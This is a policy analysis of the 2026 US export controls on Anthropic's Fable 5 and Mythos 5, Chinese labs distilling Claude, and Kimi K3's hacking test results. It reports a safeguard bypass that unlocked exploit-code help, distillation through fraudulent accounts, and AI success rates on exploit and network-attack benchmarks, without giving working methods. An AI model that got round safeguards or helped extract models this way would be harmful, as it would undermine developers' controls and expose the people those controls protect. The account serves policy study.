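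A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities, saying its "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust in the company, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). This complaint is more about Anthropic's conduct than about the model, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, described the flaw as minor. The company said the bypass had worked for one kind of task, and no tester had found a "universal" method that would unlock hacking help in general. It described the vulnerabilities as few, simple and already known. It also said officials had given only verbal evidence, and argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the same standard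 applied to everyone.

In tests that Anthropic completed by the end of the month, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code exploiting the single flaw. Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the results are specific, and someone with Amazon's report and ordinary access to the other models could repeat the tests.

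Anthropic's first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which the company first described on 30 June. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq cites public reporting that the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws, whereas Anthropic says the flaws were known. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. A company might do that to satisfy a regulator, even if it thought the original problem was trivial.

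Other evidence mostly favours Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Any such approval would have come before officials heard about Amazon's finding, so it doesn't show that they were wrong to reconsider.

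Both accounts could be true, because Amodei may have dismissed officials' concerns too quickly even if they were about a small problem. But rudeness or carelessness on a call with the Treasury would be an odd reason for a worldwide licence requirement, because it doesn't change the risk that a foreign spy will misuse a model.

Some people suspected a grudge left over from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company. The judge who ruled against the Pentagon in August found that it had punished Anthropic for its criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports. But that ruling was about another department, and Commerce settled its own dispute with Anthropic in less than three weeks.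 GPT-5.5 is better evidence of unequal treatment. Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws without any bypass, yet Commerce did not restrict it.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

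Lutnick acted three days after the models came out. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked him whether Commerce had first followed the public process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Commerce could reasonably answer that an interim power would be of little use if officials had to wait for public comments first. But the power applies to technology that officials have identified through a process that includes those comments, so "interim" more naturally means the period between identifying a technology and finishing a permanent rule. On that reading, Lutnick used the power too early.

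The word "technology" is also a problem. ECRA defines it as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else. A chip design qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to make the chip. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never said what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. If he had named tools for breaking into computers, Anthropic could have cited its test results, which showed that eight other models could do the same task, to argue that its own models were hardly necessary. That argument would work for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it would be weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

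Lutnick's other power comes from section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can do this without identifying an emerging technology or asking for public comment.

This was the safer choice, and there was a reasonable factual case for it. A foreign military-intelligence service would surely like to have Mythos 5. The case for including Fable 5 depends on whether the service could steal the weights or only get answers from the public website. Anthropic's classifiers would block most of what it wanted from the website, but it could run stolen weights without them, which would make Fable 5 about as useful to it as Mythos 5.

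Both powers let BIS act by letter, but neither clearly covers the letter's effect on ordinary customers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Foreign customers can use Fable 5 but never receive its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown writes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. If the opinions apply to language models, Anthropic needed no licence to let a customer in Toronto use Fable 5.

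The government's best reply is that a language model differs from the software BIS had in mind in 2009. A payroll program rearranges a customer's own figures, whereas Fable 5 can explain a flaw the customer did not know about. That explanation may itself be controlled technical information, in which case sending it to a foreigner is an export. Lawfare wrote that the deemed-export rule gave the order at least a facially plausible basis, which the Pentagon's designation lacked.

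An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the same argument and finds that the letter doesn't fit it. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers might reveal. A customer who could ask for dangerous information has not yet received any, and BIS has said that such potential access is not a release. An order restricting particular kinds of answers would have avoided this problem, since every answer reaches a user.

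The government's position is much stronger for Anthropic's own employees. An engineer who can open the weights or the training code sees far more than a customer does, and the deemed-export rule has always been aimed at people showing controlled technology to foreign colleagues. The government's position is also much stronger for copying the weights to a data centre abroad. An order limited to those cases would have been fairly conventional and would have left the public website running.

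BIS can also abandon its old opinions, which were advice to companies, not statutes. Lutnick had just stated the rule in a letter to Anthropic, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised by it. Other cloud companies could claim surprise, and Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning might extend to any cloud product that finds security flaws and has foreign users.

Another objection is that Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, while Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian lawyer with no connection to military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. A rule that allows licences for "specific" exports also seems an odd basis for restricting all of them.

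A Russian spy could get access through a front company in Dubai or a borrowed account in Canada, and section 744.22 covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. Since Anthropic couldn't tell one foreign customer from another, officials could argue that only a worldwide requirement would work. ECRA's power over emerging technologies isn't limited to particular countries, so Lutnick could cite it to justify the order's breadth and cite section 744.22 to address the danger. This argument is reasonable for a few days of emergency, but it weakens with time, because Commerce could have quickly licensed low-risk customers and instead took two weeks to exempt anyone.

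Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. The government can answer that legislators often write bills to settle a doubt or confirm what an agency already does, and that courts give little weight to bills Congress has not passed. This answer is largely right, since the wording of the existing statute matters more.

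The objection about hosted access would have been the hardest for Commerce to answer in court. The department had good authority to stop Anthropic from sending weights to China or showing them to a Chinese engineer, but its authority over a Canadian typing a question into a web page was doubtful.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in the federal court in Washington, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside.

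The court never ruled on Legion's case. The order ended a week after the complaint, which left nothing for a judge to block. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm whose lawyers represented Legion.

Legion's argument, that the statute did not give Commerce this power at all, was promising. Courts can't review what the government puts on its control lists, but they are more willing to hear claims that an agency lacks the authority to act. A ruling might have settled whether access to a hosted model is an export.

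Anthropic was in a better position to sue, since the letter was addressed to it, but it chose to negotiate. It had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and each week without its best product made that harder. The talks took 18 days, whereas a lawsuit might have taken a year. Nuclear companies in the 1960s also had strong business reasons to cooperate with the agency that regulated them. Because Anthropic did not sue, Commerce did not have to defend its broad reading of the law and could use it again.

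### Requests before release

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls these partners government-approved. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks.

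No licence requirement for GPT-5.6 is known, but two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI may not have needed one to persuade it to release the model to a small group first. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had sued the government on Legion's behalf and so were not impartial, argues that the threat of such letters makes the voluntary review compulsory in practice. The point is hard to dispute, because a developer that declines to show officials a model now knows that they can stop its sale within an afternoon. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to begin with a small group, since Anthropic had done the same with Mythos 5 before anyone ordered it to.

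Anthropic's promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* go further than the three commitments in Lutnick's letter. The company says it will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and lend them staff during the tests. It also says it will tell the government about serious bypasses, provide computing power for government research, and work on a common industry standard. It wants binding rules for every frontier developer.

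The executive order gave officials 60 days to design classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Secret tests are harder for developers to game, but developers also can't be sure whether their next model will qualify. Mondaq noted that the government had published none of the procedures or definitions by the time Commerce lifted the controls. Exempting American open-weight models would remove the check on models that can't be withdrawn once released.

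Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score near the bottom on the first measure. The scale would give officials a better basis for a decision than a telephone call, although companies that sell the models have an interest in low scores.

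The settlement does not limit Commerce in the same way. Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no say in whether the restriction was imposed or lifted.

### Allied governments

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model three days after its release, along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The partial reopening on 26 June openly favoured American organisations. It allowed a German employee of a listed American bank to use Mythos 5 but excluded German banks.

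The State of AI, a small news site, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the Group of Seven summit in France as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and that European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". Lutnick and Amodei were both due to attend the summit.

These were speeches, and a government that wants its own frontier model still needs chips, engineers and several years. Foreign companies could respond more quickly by keeping a second supplier. The order gave both governments and companies a new reason to seek alternatives. American officials had previously restricted what China could buy, but now they had cut off a product that allies were already using, without warning and over a flaw they never publicly described.

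The order was meant to keep a capability under American control, but it may encourage other countries to develop it. McNamara's argument for selling enriched uranium on attractive terms applies here too, because a reliable supply of hosted American models gives other countries less reason to build their own. The 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable made that supply look less reliable.

### What the order did to copying

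Lutnick was trying to keep foreign spies from using the models, and nothing known about his letters concerns replication. The shutdown did prevent one kind of copying between 12 June and 1 July, because nobody could query Fable 5 and use its answers to train another model.

That was largely because Anthropic could not identify its American users. The letter did not restrict them, so if Anthropic had been able to tell who they were, an American competitor could have kept collecting answers, and a foreign one could have looked for an American to collect them on its behalf. Anyone who had collected answers between 9 and 12 June could keep using them, and collection could resume in July, subject to Anthropic's efforts to detect it.

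Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. Under a second order, it could use that information to block foreign customers while still serving Americans. Business customers would then have to do some of the checking. National Law Review notes that a company's internal tools and automated agents may pass requests to a restricted model without anyone choosing to use it, so an employer would need to know which of its foreign staff could reach the model indirectly. Such screening would make an order less disruptive for American users, and officials would be more willing to issue one, but the model could still be copied domestically.

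The letter did little against theft, because a foreign intelligence service breaking into Anthropic's servers would ignore a licence requirement. Until 26 June the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which would have kept some potential insider threats away from the models but also excluded people working on the safeguards. Better server security would protect the weights more, but Lutnick's reported conditions concern misuse and future releases, not how the weights are stored.

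The letter did not hinder rivals that were rebuilding the capability, because it did not bind them or the cloud companies that rent them chips. If it slowed any developer, it slowed Anthropic, whose engineers spent much of June on a new classifier and on meetings in Washington.

The shutdown was still fast compared with the earlier cases. The State Department's letter to Defense Distributed left copies of the pistol files online. By Anthropic's count, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before Commerce wrote to it, and that evening none of them could use the model. This was possible because Anthropic's customers had never possessed the model. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, three days would have been plenty of time for copies to reach every country Lutnick was worried about, and his letter would have achieved about as much as the State Department's.

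Commerce could issue a general rule instead of a letter. Mayer Brown suggests listing models with specified abilities under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that the control list doesn't yet cover. The threshold would then be public and binding on every American developer. Such a listing would still face the objection that hosted access is not an export. It also would not restrict China's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it.

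## Copying through a model's answers, and open-weight releases from China

Four months before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of training their models on answers from Claude, its family of models. It said the companies had used fraudulent customer accounts to ask Claude a very large number of questions, but did not claim that anyone had broken into its servers. American law deals poorly with this kind of copying, and it can do even less once a Chinese developer publishes the resulting weights.

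### What a model's answers can teach

To distil a model, a copier sends it many questions and trains a second model on the answers. This training adjusts the second model's weights so that it is more likely to write what the first one wrote. In the version of the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the second model learned from the probability that the first gave to each possible answer. A copier who is a paying customer usually sees only the finished text, which contains less information, and so needs to ask more questions. The copier can also use the first model to score the second model's answers, then use the scores as rewards in further training.

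In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the effect by training a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own R1 model. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it reached only 47 percent. Mathematics suits the method because developers copying a model can check its answers and discard the wrong ones.

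The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training data or the knowledge needed to build its successor, and learns little about how to handle requests the teacher refuses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International that distilled products can appear to match American models on selected benchmarks. That leaves their performance on other tasks uncertain.

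Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for its open-weight model Olmo 3. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) therefore defines "adversarial distillation" by its circumstances, as extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. The definition would not cover an American start-up that copied an American rival in the same way.

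### The allegation of February 2026

Anthropic said on 23 February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
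|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and replies on political subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

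OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a memo to Congress described in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). None of the three companies had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with them and has long supported export controls, and it published totals rather than records that an outsider could check. But it also made specific claims, saying it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services.

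It is harder to establish how much the answers helped. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but there appears to be no independent estimate. Making one would require training the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do.

If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total about 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 30 trillion or so in a large training run. But developers use examples like these late in training, where a small number can change a model a great deal. MiniMax's exchanges are about sixteen times as numerous as the examples in DeepSeek's 2025 experiment, while DeepSeek's own alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth as numerous as those examples. So Claude's answers could plausibly have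 made a real difference to MiniMax's coding model, but they probably explain much less about DeepSeek's.

Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create its new Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot must have done most of K3's training earlier. Fable 5 could have helped with the final stages of training, and earlier Claude models could have helped for longer, but Moonshot would still have had to pay for a very large training run.

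### Law, threats and bills

Developers' terms of service are private contracts. Anthropic can close an account that breaks them, but suing a laboratory in Beijing would be slow and probably useless. Fortune (2026) described the February complaint as alleging that the companies had violated corporate law, but Anthropic cited its own terms. Prosecutors could also try federal statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets, but the White House memo judged both inadequate for extraction on this scale, according to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report.

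The most direct defence is to find out who the customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping access easy. A developer that asks every customer for a passport will lose some honest ones, who can now download a Chinese model without an account. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also changed its products in October to make its models' reasoning harder to collect.

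The Commerce Department could put an offending company on its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending it American chips or other items covered by the EAR. In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said some listings seemed certain, but by mid-October Zhou had found none made over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to use the list.

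A listing would hurt a company that needs Nvidia's chips, but it might not cut off the company's access to Claude, because it is unclear whether using a hosted model is an export. It also wouldn't stop the company from publishing its models. The United States listed Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping China's military, and Z.ai still released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

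Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions. Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, reports that Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and expected a valuation of about $50 billion, so blocking its dollar payments and its dealings with American investors could seriously hurt the company. Such a threat might deter a company from starting to copy. But an IEEPA order forbidding Americans to download Moonshot's weights might conflict with the exemption for informational materials.

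Congress has mostly considered ways to push the executive branch to use these powers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract American models. Officials would then have to consider sanctioning those entities or adding them to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, but in mid-November Hansen was still calling on Congress to pass it.

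何 reports that critics object to the bill's reliance on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private contract could determine who faces federal sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want officials to publish a summary of the evidence before naming a company. Both changes seem sensible, since the main witness in most cases will be a competitor of the accused.

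A more modest, bipartisan bill reported in October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

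The antitrust exemption that the Manhattan Institute would offer in return for open releases is still a proposal, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation without it. They would have more reason to worry about antitrust law if they agreed to refuse a particular reseller, because competitors who jointly decide whom to serve can look like a cartel.

| Measure against distillation | Status in early December 2026 |
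|---|---|
| Terms of service and identity checks | In force, as contracts and company policy |
| Computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes | Law, but the White House considers them inadequate |
| Entity List | Existing power; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Sanctions under IEEPA | Existing power; threatened in July |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, approved by a House committee |
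| NIST guidance on distillation attacks | Bill |
| Antitrust exemption for sharing evidence | Proposal |

The new measures are aimed at foreign copiers and would change little for a domestic one.

### Kimi K3

According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them, whatever Moonshot or any government later decides.

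The US government had eleven days' notice of the release but no export licence to refuse, because a Chinese company was publishing its own weights from China, beyond the reach of American export rules. Only the Chinese government had a practical chance to stop the release, and Uren reported that week that it was considering export restrictions on China's own open models.

Sharma writes that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. The gap was wider in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tested the model jointly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning a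 software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This is plausible because Anthropic's classifiers block most hacking requests to its public models, so anyone copying their answers could collect few about hacking. If distillation is the cause, refusing dangerous requests protects a developer against some copying as well as misuse. But K3 might have had less training on such tasks, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

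In another test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the evaluators had deliberately left vulnerable. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

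One success in ten is more worrying in an open model than in a hosted one, because no provider can cut off an attacker who runs K3 on his own machines. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time. But ten trials are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and a real network would have defenders who might notice the first failed attempt. K3's safeguards did not block the hacking tasks, and users could have removed those safeguards from a downloaded copy anyway.

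CAISI's estimates for other Chinese models also depend on what it measures. In 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed American ones in performance, security and cost, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In April 2026 it tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, but that the cost disadvantage had largely gone. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison. V4's cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

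An eight-month lag can matter a great deal to a defender who needs time to fix flaws before attackers find them, but it matters much less to a company that wants to summarise customer complaints, because an eight-month-old model already does that well.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam, writing in Lawfare in September, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if officials target the right chokepoints, which must be scarce things that a developer or user still needs.

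Computing power is the most obvious thing the government could restrict for a developer. Even a company that trains a model on a rival's answers needs chips to do it, which is an argument Anthropic makes for keeping the chip controls. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest GB300 chips and used additional computing capacity in Thailand. If that is true, the government missed a chance to hinder K3 before it was built.

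The government could also restrict access to American models, since a Chinese company can't distil a model it can't query. The legal basis for such a restriction is doubtful, as the order against Anthropic showed, and enforcement would rely on the same identity checks that copiers have already evaded. The restriction would work best in the months after an American release, when no open model offers comparable answers.

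The need for computing power might also restrict the use of a published model. At one byte per parameter, K3 needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights. Few people own that many, so most would use K3 through a hosting company. A government can order a host in its own territory to drop a model, but export law is poorly suited to this, because an American host that serves American customers exports nothing, and foreign customers can find a host elsewhere. Compressed versions and smaller models also reduce the hardware needed.

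### The House report on American users

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were already widely used, and that much of the use was hard to track. Companies chose them mainly for their cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The chairmen also concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help by supplying training data.

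*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the findings came from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and that three companies also briefed the committees. The findings on distillation therefore partly repeat what American developers and officials had already alleged, or rely on evidence the public can't see. The findings on adoption are stronger because the companies described their own systems.

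Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure. One is a support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Sanctions on Alibaba would thus have no payments from either company to block, and adding Alibaba to the Entity List would not affect a model that Airbnb already has.

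Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and has belonged to SpaceX since August, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot is correct, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American competitor through weights that anyone could download. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

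The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run a downloaded model without further contact with its maker, and replacing it may need only new software and some testing. Anysphere's plan suggests that companies can switch away from these models, though this will be harder for a company that has spent a year adapting one to its own data.

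According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the 12 recommendations in the chairmen's report include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Such bans rest on the government's power to choose its own software, so they are much easier to defend legally than a ban on private use. Airbnb could keep using Chinese models under them.

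The chairmen also want the government to help build an American alternative by supplying computing power, guaranteeing some demand through federal purchasing, and arranging lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, welcomes this as a framework for domestic distillation and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it. He also finds the report vague about the security risks of using Chinese models. This criticism is reasonable, because the warning that ordinary tests might miss a problem applies to American models too.

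Under this idea, Congress would punish Chinese companies for training on Claude's answers while helping American companies do the same with permission, which is odd but defensible. This would probably lead to more open models near the frontier, which foreigners could also download.

### Can controls stop the spread?

On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. After three years of chip restrictions, they write, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They think the restrictions may have sped this up by forcing Chinese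 companies to build cheaper systems and then give them away.

They also describe the reaction to the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the marketing, but no laboratory trains a large model in a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter.

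The OpenRouter figures show a real change, but among an unusual group. OpenRouter's users are developers who want to switch between models, while many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers buy directly. The service also does not count models that companies run on their own computers, and including them would raise the Chinese share. Uren cites a similar figure, 60 percent of American requests in August, but it covers all open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Singh reports that Chinese models account for at least 30 percent of enterprise use.

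The narrowing gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy every chip they wanted. Anthropic reads the same progress the opposite way, as a sign that Chinese companies need American models and chips to keep up. Both readings fit the public facts, but Anthropic's depends more on allegations that outsiders can't test.

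Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is strongest for models already in use, since no American licence could have recalled K3's weights. Just Security also treats China's open-weight releases as evidence that denial has limits.

Their argument is less persuasive about the most dangerous abilities, which they concede might justify controls. In the joint test, K3 failed to match the best American models on about half the ExploitBench tasks. A control that kept such a gap open for six or eight months would give software companies time to find and fix flaws with the stronger models first. Whether American controls can do that depends largely on how well they stop the companies training the next models like K3 from buying or renting advanced chips.

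## Controls on the computing power needed to train a rival model

An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. During training, chips are often idle until data reaches them, so a developer might get 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 7,900 years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the training size at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A developer that wants to finish in three months needs about 32,000 H100s, a fast network connecting them, and roughly as much electricity as a town uses.

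Unlike training methods, chips must be manufactured. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Officials can therefore concentrate on a few suppliers, as the Atomic Energy Commission could with enriched uranium. Unlike uranium, however, a chip can be used remotely, so its owner can rent it by the hour to a customer on another continent.

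In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, and extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' purchases in third countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was not enforced, would have extended chip licensing worldwide. A year later BIS loosened the policy and began considering licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

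### The rule of November 2026

These controls did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand fell in China. Data centres in those countries sold computing time to Chinese customers. One supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

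The following week, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to skip advance notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

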